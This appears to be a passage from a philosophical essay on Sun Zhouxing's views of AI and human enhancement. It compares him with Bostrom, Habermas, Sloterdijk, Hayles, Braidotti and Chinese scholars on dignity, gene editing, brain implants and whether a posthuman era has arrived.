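According to Su, Sun says that AI still cannot replace human feeling, life experience and embodied memory, which is roughly what a painter's hand retains from years of work. Sun adds that humanities scholars must work out what cannot be digitised or computed to defend their disciplines.

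"AI cannot replace my feelings" is a weaker claim than "AI has no feelings", and easier to defend. Sun Yao, the painter whose exhibition prompted the interview, describes the struggle with the canvas as an experience that belongs to the individual. An AI with feelings of its own would not take that experience away from him, any more than another painter does. If Sun Zhouxing means this, he can accept that AI is creative and perhaps self-aware without giving up his claim. But then what remains for humans is each person's own life, which nobody else can live, rather than a field of work such as art or philosophy.

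The stronger claim would be a poor basis for human worth because the next model could disprove it. Nicolelis told Miles that text composed by a computer would have no metaphors and no irony, and language models now produce both. Also, if worth came from art and philosophy, people who do neither would have less of it, and if it came from embodied memory, newborns would have less. Dignity as Kant understood it does not depend on talent, so it avoids this inequality.

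Feeling is a better candidate. Pain matters because it hurts, not because machines lack it. If engineers built a machine that could suffer, its suffering would matter too, and a child's toothache would matter as much as before.

Some Chinese philosophers want to give up the search for a boundary. Sun Xiangchen, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *哲学AI* ("Philosophical AI"), criticise a "negative" philosophy that tries to maintain an "ontological isolation" between humans and AI. Sun Xiangchen teaches at Fudan, where Sun Zhouxing gave his lecture, and Jia and Zhang are at Microsoft. All three want philosophers to supply the concepts that AI will need as it develops. Sun Zhouxing's last remainder looks like the kind of isolation they criticise, but his practical proposals are closer to their programme.

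### Concept design and the age of boredom

Sun thinks the main task of the humanities is "concept design" (观念设计). Anyone can now make a film with a video generator, he tells Su, but they still need a good story and a good idea. He thinks artists who work by hand should also stop competing on technique. He expects handicraft to revive within five to ten years because people's hands are losing their abilities. But he thinks it matters little whether an artist uses a brush or an algorithm, as long as the idea comes across.

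It is not clear why AI should take over technique but not ideas. Sun himself says that AI has a creativity its designers did not put there, and Sun Yao thinks that the artistic ideas AI forms may well go beyond human imagination. Concept design makes more sense as a human responsibility than as something only humans can do, because even if an AI has better ideas about how people might live, people still have to decide which of them to live by.

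Sun dismisses technology leaders' promise that new jobs will replace the old ones, as in earlier industrial revolutions. He thinks AI replaces human work more completely than steam and electricity did. This leaves the hard problems of how to organise leisure for everyone and who will support people without work. He wants society to redistribute wealth, and says welfare states have already made preparations and believes China is making them too. He does not say what to tax, or whether everyone should receive the same income.

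He says more about what people would do with the time. He expects an "age of long life and boredom" (长生无聊时代), in which philosophers and artists help people plan very long lives, find new kinds of happiness and meet their spiritual needs. He also intends to write on philosophical counselling, because so many people now have psychological troubles. Much of this sounds like the comfortable world of Nietzsche's last humans. Sun presumably wants people to create and not just be content, but "new kinds of happiness" could mean either.

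### Debate and letting be

Sun's phrase "unless we decide to stop it" leaves open who "we" are, but he told Yitiao that every citizen should join the discussion of technology and its consequences. As an example, he tells Su about *1000 Gestalten*, a performance that moved him. Around the time of the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, a thousand performers covered themselves in clay and walked through the city like zombies. Sun understood this as a protest against politics under the rule of technology. He also remarks that the summit seemed to have discussed nothing, so by his account the performance was a great work of art but led to no decision.

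His doubt about judging AI need not rule out such a debate. Patients decide whether to have an operation even though they can't judge the surgeon's technique, and citizens can likewise decide what they want AI to do in their schools or hospitals without knowing whether it is conscious. But Sun proposes no procedure for turning their views into a decision, and without one the rule of technology continues.

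Sun's advice to "let be" concerns each person's own attitude. He explains it as not wanting too much and not being in too much of a hurry. This is very close to Heidegger's *Gelassenheit*, though Sun does not mention Heidegger when he gives the advice. Heidegger took the word, usually translated "releasement", from the medieval mystic Meister Eckhart, for whom it meant giving up self-will. In a 1955 speech in his home town, Heidegger applied it to technology, arguing that people can use devices yet stay free of them, saying yes and no at the same time.

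This advice could restrain enhancement by weakening the desire for it. Someone who does not want too much may not want to live to 150. But the advice is unclear about what to let be. A person could refuse a gene edit to leave the body as it is, or accept the edit to let technology take its course.

Heidegger saw a special danger in biology. In the same speech he discussed a chemist's prediction that scientists would soon be able to build and alter living matter at will, and said that the hydrogen bomb meant little compared with this attack on human life. Yet releasement works best for things that people can stop using, such as a phone, and a person can't stop using a gene that their parents edited before they were born.

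### Adding "I don't know"

Sun's last proposal is to move from a binary to a ternary system. He tells Su that binary thinking sets yes against no, when the answer is often "I don't know". This confuses having a third answer with ternary arithmetic, which writes numbers using the digits 0, 1 and 2. Five, for example, is 101 in binary and 12 in ternary. Quanta Magazine's *How Base 3 Computing Beats Binary* (2024) describes ternary as "long explored but infrequently embraced". A ternary computer might be more efficient, but it could not compute anything that a binary one cannot.

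Three-valued logic fits his example. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz introduced a third value in 1920 for statements about an undecided future, and Stephen Kleene later used one for cases that a computation leaves undefined. Existing computers can use it, since ordinary databases already return "unknown" when an entry is missing. In Kleene's system, however, if nobody knows whether a gene edit is safe, then "the edit is safe or it is not safe" is also unknown, although it seems plainly true. One can avoid this problem by keeping two truth values and treating "I don't know" as a fact about the speaker.

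Either way, "I don't know" does not settle what to do, because a clinic that is unsure about an edit must still carry it out or refuse. Sun's third answer would need a rule for acting under ignorance before it could set a limit. Releasement suggests one, though Sun does not state it, which is that people should for now refuse to do anything whose effects nobody knows and nobody could undo. This rule would permit most uses of a phone and forbid most edits to an embryo, including the one for long life that Sun told Yitiao he could not decide about.

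## How Sun compares with transhumanists and posthumanists

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford when he wrote *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), defends transhumanism, the view that humans may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits. He sees it as an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. He argues in the paper that an unedited genome carries risks too, some of them grave, whereas a ban on gene edits with unknown effects treats it as the safe choice.

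Sun shares much of this forecast, and in the essay on Marx he expects a new form of human being to appear soon. But he doubts that the change will be an improvement. Editing an embryo so that the person lives 150 years shows only part of this disagreement, because the edit doesn't change the mind. Suppose also that a woman of forty has an implant that connects her brain to an AI. At first it supplies names she has forgotten. Ten years later it also weighs her decisions, and she can no longer tell which thoughts began with her.

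### Bostrom's two kinds of dignity

Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, a right to basic respect that nobody can lose, from dignity as excellence, which people have to very different degrees. The long-lived child and the woman with the implant both keep their moral status. In his view, that status depends on what a being is and could become, not on where it came from. He would grant recognition to beings of "flesh or silicon".

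The woman's dignity in the second sense, excellence, is less secure. Bostrom says that the people in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* are not posthuman, because their rulers have stunted them and trained them not to want independent thought. If the implant did the same to the woman, she would lose this kind of dignity, however clever she and the AI were together. Bostrom would try to persuade her not to use it, but he would not forbid it unless she harmed someone else.

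Fukuyama fears that enhanced people would stop respecting everyone else. Bostrom answers that societies have extended full moral status to women, the poor and non-white people without taking it from anyone. He also points out that the tallest ninety per cent of people could already gang up on the shortest tenth, but don't. But height gives people little power over one another. If enhanced people were as far ahead of everyone else as Sun thinks AI may be, the law might not restrain them, and others would depend on their goodwill. Bostrom partly accepts this for the extreme case, since he says anyone who creates a being able to take over the planet must make sure it has humane inclinations.

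Sun and Bostrom differ more over boredom than over dignity. Sun expects very long lives to be boring and wants philosophers and artists to help. Bostrom's posthumans could control their emotions, so a bored woman of 130 could turn the boredom off. She would then have no reason to change a life that had perhaps become empty. The bioethicist Leon Kass predicts that mastery over human nature will end in this kind of contentment, and he cites Nietzsche's last man. Bostrom rightly says that Kass has not shown this to be inevitable. But Bostrom's own safeguards are education and persuasion, which work less well on people who can make themselves content at will.

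Sun could also ask Bostrom who does the choosing. *“超人類主義”是主體形而上學的新形式* ("Transhumanism as a New Form of Subject Metaphysics") traces transhumanism to Descartes and to Nietzsche's "metaphysics of will", a criticism that would suit Sun, who has translated Heidegger. Bostrom wants people to reform their natures in line with humane values and their own aspirations. That is easy to picture if their values stay the same, but the woman's implant may change the values by which she judges it.

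Bostrom replies that a hunter-gatherer might already consider us posthuman, yet we have not lost our dignity. This reply has the same weakness as Han's cooking example, because the people judging the change are the ones it produced. *The New Atlantis*'s "Commentary on Bostrom" makes a related complaint about his use of the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who described dignity as people experience it. The commentator says that Bostrom leaps into an imagined posthuman world and ignores Kolnai's warnings against such a world.

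Transhumanists disagree about whether Nietzsche is a forerunner of their movement. Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, finds fundamental similarities between the overhuman and the posthuman, while Bostrom sees only superficial ones. If the overhuman's task is to create values, Bostrom seems closer to the truth, and Sun can take Nietzsche seriously without endorsing enhancement.

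### Sloterdijk and Habermas on selecting people

German philosophers had already debated these questions. In his 1999 lecture "Rules for the Human Zoo" (translated into Danish as *Regler for menneskeparken*), Peter Sloterdijk answers Heidegger's "Letter on Humanism". He defines humanism as making friends at a distance through writing, borrowing the novelist Jean Paul's remark that books are thick letters to friends. In his account, humanists hoped that the right reading would tame people, while the Roman amphitheatre and its successors brutalised them. Radio, television and computer networks have since replaced books as the main thing that holds a society together.

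In *The Evil Berger in the Good Berger's Habit*, Conty (2016) explains that Sloterdijk praises Heidegger for exposing the barbarian inside the humanist, but thinks Heidegger's gentle shepherd of being hides a shepherd who breeds his flock. Sloterdijk argues that people have always tamed and bred one another, and that biotechnology will force them to do it knowingly. He calls for a code to govern this power but does not write one.

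Sun comes close to the first half of this argument. He tells Su that text once had about 85 per cent of the "weight" among the media of traditional civilisation, and that images and sound are now displacing it. The figure seems hard to measure, but the trend is familiar. Both men also go back about 2,500 years, Sloterdijk to the start of written philosophy and Sun to the origin of the values he thinks are failing. Sloterdijk's account would explain why Sun's survey figures on students who read no books might matter to ethics. If people learned humane values by reading, those values could weaken without any change to the genome. Confucians, who trained for centuries by memorising a canon, would have as much to lose as Europeans.

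The claim that people have always bred one another is awkward for Sun because, if true, it means there were never any wholly natural humans. He could answer that marriage customs and schooling changed people slowly and that nobody could use them to rewrite a chosen gene, but that difference, though large, is one of degree.

Jürgen Habermas took the opposite side. Sloterdijk accused him of organising the press campaign against the lecture, and two years later Habermas published *The Future of Human Nature*, his case against genetic design. He argues that children can answer back to their upbringing. A daughter whose parents push her towards music can argue with them, give it up at sixteen and later decide that they were right. But if her parents had designed her genome, she could never reply to that decision, so she and they would not be equals in the way that free people normally are. Habermas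 makes an exception for severe hereditary disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would agree to avoid it.

Bostrom replies that a person whose genes were edited has as much choice as she would if chance had picked them, and possibly more if the edit gives her extra abilities. He also recalls that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation. This is a good answer to the worry that she will *feel* unfree, but it does not quite answer Habermas's point about equality, because chance is not a person to whom she could be unequal.

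Sloterdijk replies more convincingly that once people have the power to select, declining to use it is also a decision. Parents who refuse a safe longevity edit have decided how long their daughter is likely to live, and she cannot contest that decision either. Extra years also leave her free to make her own plans, which a talent chosen by her parents might not. Habermas's argument therefore works better against designing a child to be a violinist than against giving her a longer life. The unknown risk to later generations is a stronger objection than his to the edit in this example.

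Ji (2020), in *人类增强伦理中的伦理自然主义批判* (on ethical naturalism and human enhancement), thinks Habermas relies too much on metaphysical intuition to justify legal control. This charge is damaging because Habermas wanted an argument that people of any worldview could accept. Ji prefers to examine enhancement technologies empirically. That approach would suit Sun's worry about the gene pool, which is about consequences, better than his worry about what natural humans are.

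The implant raises a different problem for Habermas, because the woman consented to it. He thinks of free people as giving one another reasons and answering for them. If the AI supplies her reasons, her friends may unknowingly be arguing with the AI instead of her.

### What posthumanists would keep

Posthumanists reject the idea that humans are the centre and measure of everything. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles wrote one of the founding books, *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), against the belief that a mind is a pattern of information that could move from a brain to a computer unchanged. She hopes for a posthuman who uses information technology and still accepts being mortal and embodied. Her nightmare is a culture of people who think of their bodies as fashion accessories, although Hu (2023), in *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* (on transhumans, posthumans and alienation), cites her for the claim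 that the body will become one.

Hayles is the closest of these authors to Sun's lecture on the "last remainder". She discusses the Macy conferences, where scientists developed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, after the Second World War. Unlike Shannon, the British physicist Donald MacKay wanted the definition of information to include a message's effect on the person who receives it, but that effect was much harder to measure, and Shannon's approach prevailed. Sun, Li and Wang report that Sun draws on Nicolelis to make a similar contrast. Hayles's argument, however, requires only that every actual thought happens in some particular body, not that computers cannot reproduce what brains do.

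Hayles would therefore not treat the implant as an invasion. People have long thought with the help of notebooks, instruments and other people, and in her view human ability can depend on such connections without being endangered by them. The woman with the implant still has a body, gets tired and will die. Hayles could criticise the implant if it made the woman forget this, but not simply because it made her less natural. Sun is also suspicious of the idea of a fixed human essence, but when he defends "natural humans", he can easily end up treating naturalness as one.

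The philosopher Rosi Braidotti adds a political objection to humanism. In *The Posthuman* (2013), she argues that the "Man" of European humanism was white, male and able-bodied, and that people who did not match him counted as less than fully human. Sun does not discuss this exclusion, but his term "natural humans" avoids it by including everyone whom technology has not remade. Braidotti also sees a person's death as an event within a larger life that continues in other bodies and species, and anyone persuaded of that would have less reason to want to live for 150 years.

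Hauser (2024), in *Od posthumanismu k hyperhumanismu* ("From Posthumanism to Hyperhumanism"), gives three causes for the crisis of humanism: criticism from feminist, postcolonial and other theorists, developments in science and technology, and the capitalism that drives those developments. Sun mostly writes about science and technology, while Braidotti's complaint does not depend on inventions such as gene editing or AI.

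Some posthumanists also want to keep much of humanism. In *Critical Posthumanism, Now*, Herbrechter argues that the "post" cannot mean simply leaving humanism behind. He wants to criticise its Eurocentrism while preserving practices such as careful reading, which he thinks people need most when politicians and scientists use obscure language. Sun similarly hopes that the humanities can teach people to keep questioning. But Herbrechter also resists technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He even proposes imagining a posthumanism without technology, drawing on Heidegger's statement that the essence of technology is nothing technical.

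Sun knows that statement well, yet he calls the rule of technology humanity's settled fate. *The Transhumanist Anthropocene* (Schütze and Latzer, 2025) criticises "AI Futurism", an ideology that presents AI as an unavoidable step into the future. Sun does not share this ideology's enthusiasm, but pessimists who say that nobody can stop a technology help the people selling it in much the same way.

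### Where the positions differ

These resemblances do not establish influence, and nothing in the interviews and lecture reports discussed so far indicates that Sun draws on Bostrom, Habermas, Sloterdijk, Hayles, Braidotti or Herbrechter. His books may well cite some of them, though, and as a Heidegger scholar who also publishes in German, he probably knows Sloterdijk's lecture.

| Position | Human nature | Dignity | Enhancement | Limits |
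|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Technology is ending the natural human | No developed theory; defends lived experience | Undecided about editing for long life | Public debate and "letting be" |
| Bostrom | Improvable, and already partly made by people | Humans and posthumans can both have it | Adults choose for themselves, and usually for their children | Prevent harm to others |
| Habermas | Parents should not design it | Requires people to meet as equals | Treatment of severe disease only | Law |
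| Sloterdijk | A product of taming and breeding | Not his main concern | People must decide, even by refusing | A code nobody has written |
| Hayles and Braidotti | No fixed essence | Not a privilege of one species | Depends on its effect on embodied life | Mortality and dependence on others |

*分道而行* ("Diverging Paths") (Su Chensheng, 2024) offers another way to sort such views, by whether they put humans at the centre, oppose doing so, or set the question aside. One of the human-centred groups is "pessimistic technological posthumanism". That label would suit Sun fairly well, since he predicts the end of natural humans but still asks what will become of them.

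### Has the posthuman era arrived?

Most of this debate is urgent only if technology is remaking humanity now, and Chinese scholars disagree about whether it is. Chen (2021) says that posthumanism has already become reality and looks to Confucius and Mencius for help. Hu thinks that people have not yet become transhuman or posthuman. Herbrechter finds no consensus among posthumanists either.

In *技术现象学视域下赛博格生存的考察* (on cyborg existence), Wei Meng and Ma Delin (2026) give the most detailed argument that the posthuman era has not arrived. They accept that people are becoming more closely tied to machines, and they describe three stages: internet platforms changed how people learn, smartphones extended that change to every hour of the day, and generative AI is now making people and machines joint authors. But they think the word "era" implies a finished condition, and they say two things have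 not yet happened.

Wei and Ma argue that technology has not fundamentally changed everyday life, because new devices still depend on the old ones. They cite the Rabbit R1, a pocket AI assistant launched in 2024, which did little that a phone's voice assistant could not. Driverless taxis in Beijing and Wuhan met safety complaints and boycotts by taxi drivers. Wei and Ma also argue that technology has not changed the basic structure of existence, since nobody can live in a virtual space, and AI has not become a subject that can meet people as an equal. They mention companies that "revive" the dead as chatbots, and say these chatbots sound mechanical as soon as the conversation calls for a white lie.

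Sun has several replies. Wei and Ma submitted their paper in May 2025, and language models have become much better at tactful conversation since then. Wei and Ma are also not fully consistent on this point, since they say elsewhere that readers can hardly tell AI writing from human writing. The failure of one gadget does not count against Sun either, because he has always said that AI reaches people through their phones and computers, and Wei and Ma observe the same.

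Sun claims that a change is under way, not that it is complete. If an era began only once its new way of life was complete, nobody living through the start of the industrial revolution could have said that it had begun. Wei and Ma themselves write that people have gone from being natural subjects to digital ones and are speeding up their own transformation, so they concede most of what Sun says about the mind.

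Wei and Ma share some of Sun's remedies. They warn that people who enhance themselves in one respect often weaken in another, and want people to slow down. They recommend two nostalgic styles: Frutiger Aero, the glossy look of skies, water and bubbles that Microsoft and Apple used until about 2012, and vaporwave, which distorts sounds and images from the 1980s onwards. The revival of handicraft that Sun expects would serve a similar purpose. But Wei and Ma dismiss the philosopher Byung-Chul Han's appeal to silence as empty and powerless, and they might well say the same about Sun's "letting be".

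Sun's claim about the body, one half of double technicisation, is harder to defend because it is still a forecast. Hardly anyone alive today grew from an edited embryo, and a gene therapy that cures a blood disease restores health without creating a new kind of human being. Wei and Ma do not test the claim, since their examples are platforms, phones, virtual reality and AI.

It also matters which people "humanity" refers to. Schütze and Latzer argue that people are now applying the force with which they changed the planet to human nature, an idea close to Sun's in *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene*. They also report the objection that a small, rich minority did most of the damage to the climate, while poorer people suffer most of the effects. Enhancement could be just as unequal. If a clinic began selling the longevity edit, it would remake its customers' children, while most other children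 would still be born as natural humans.
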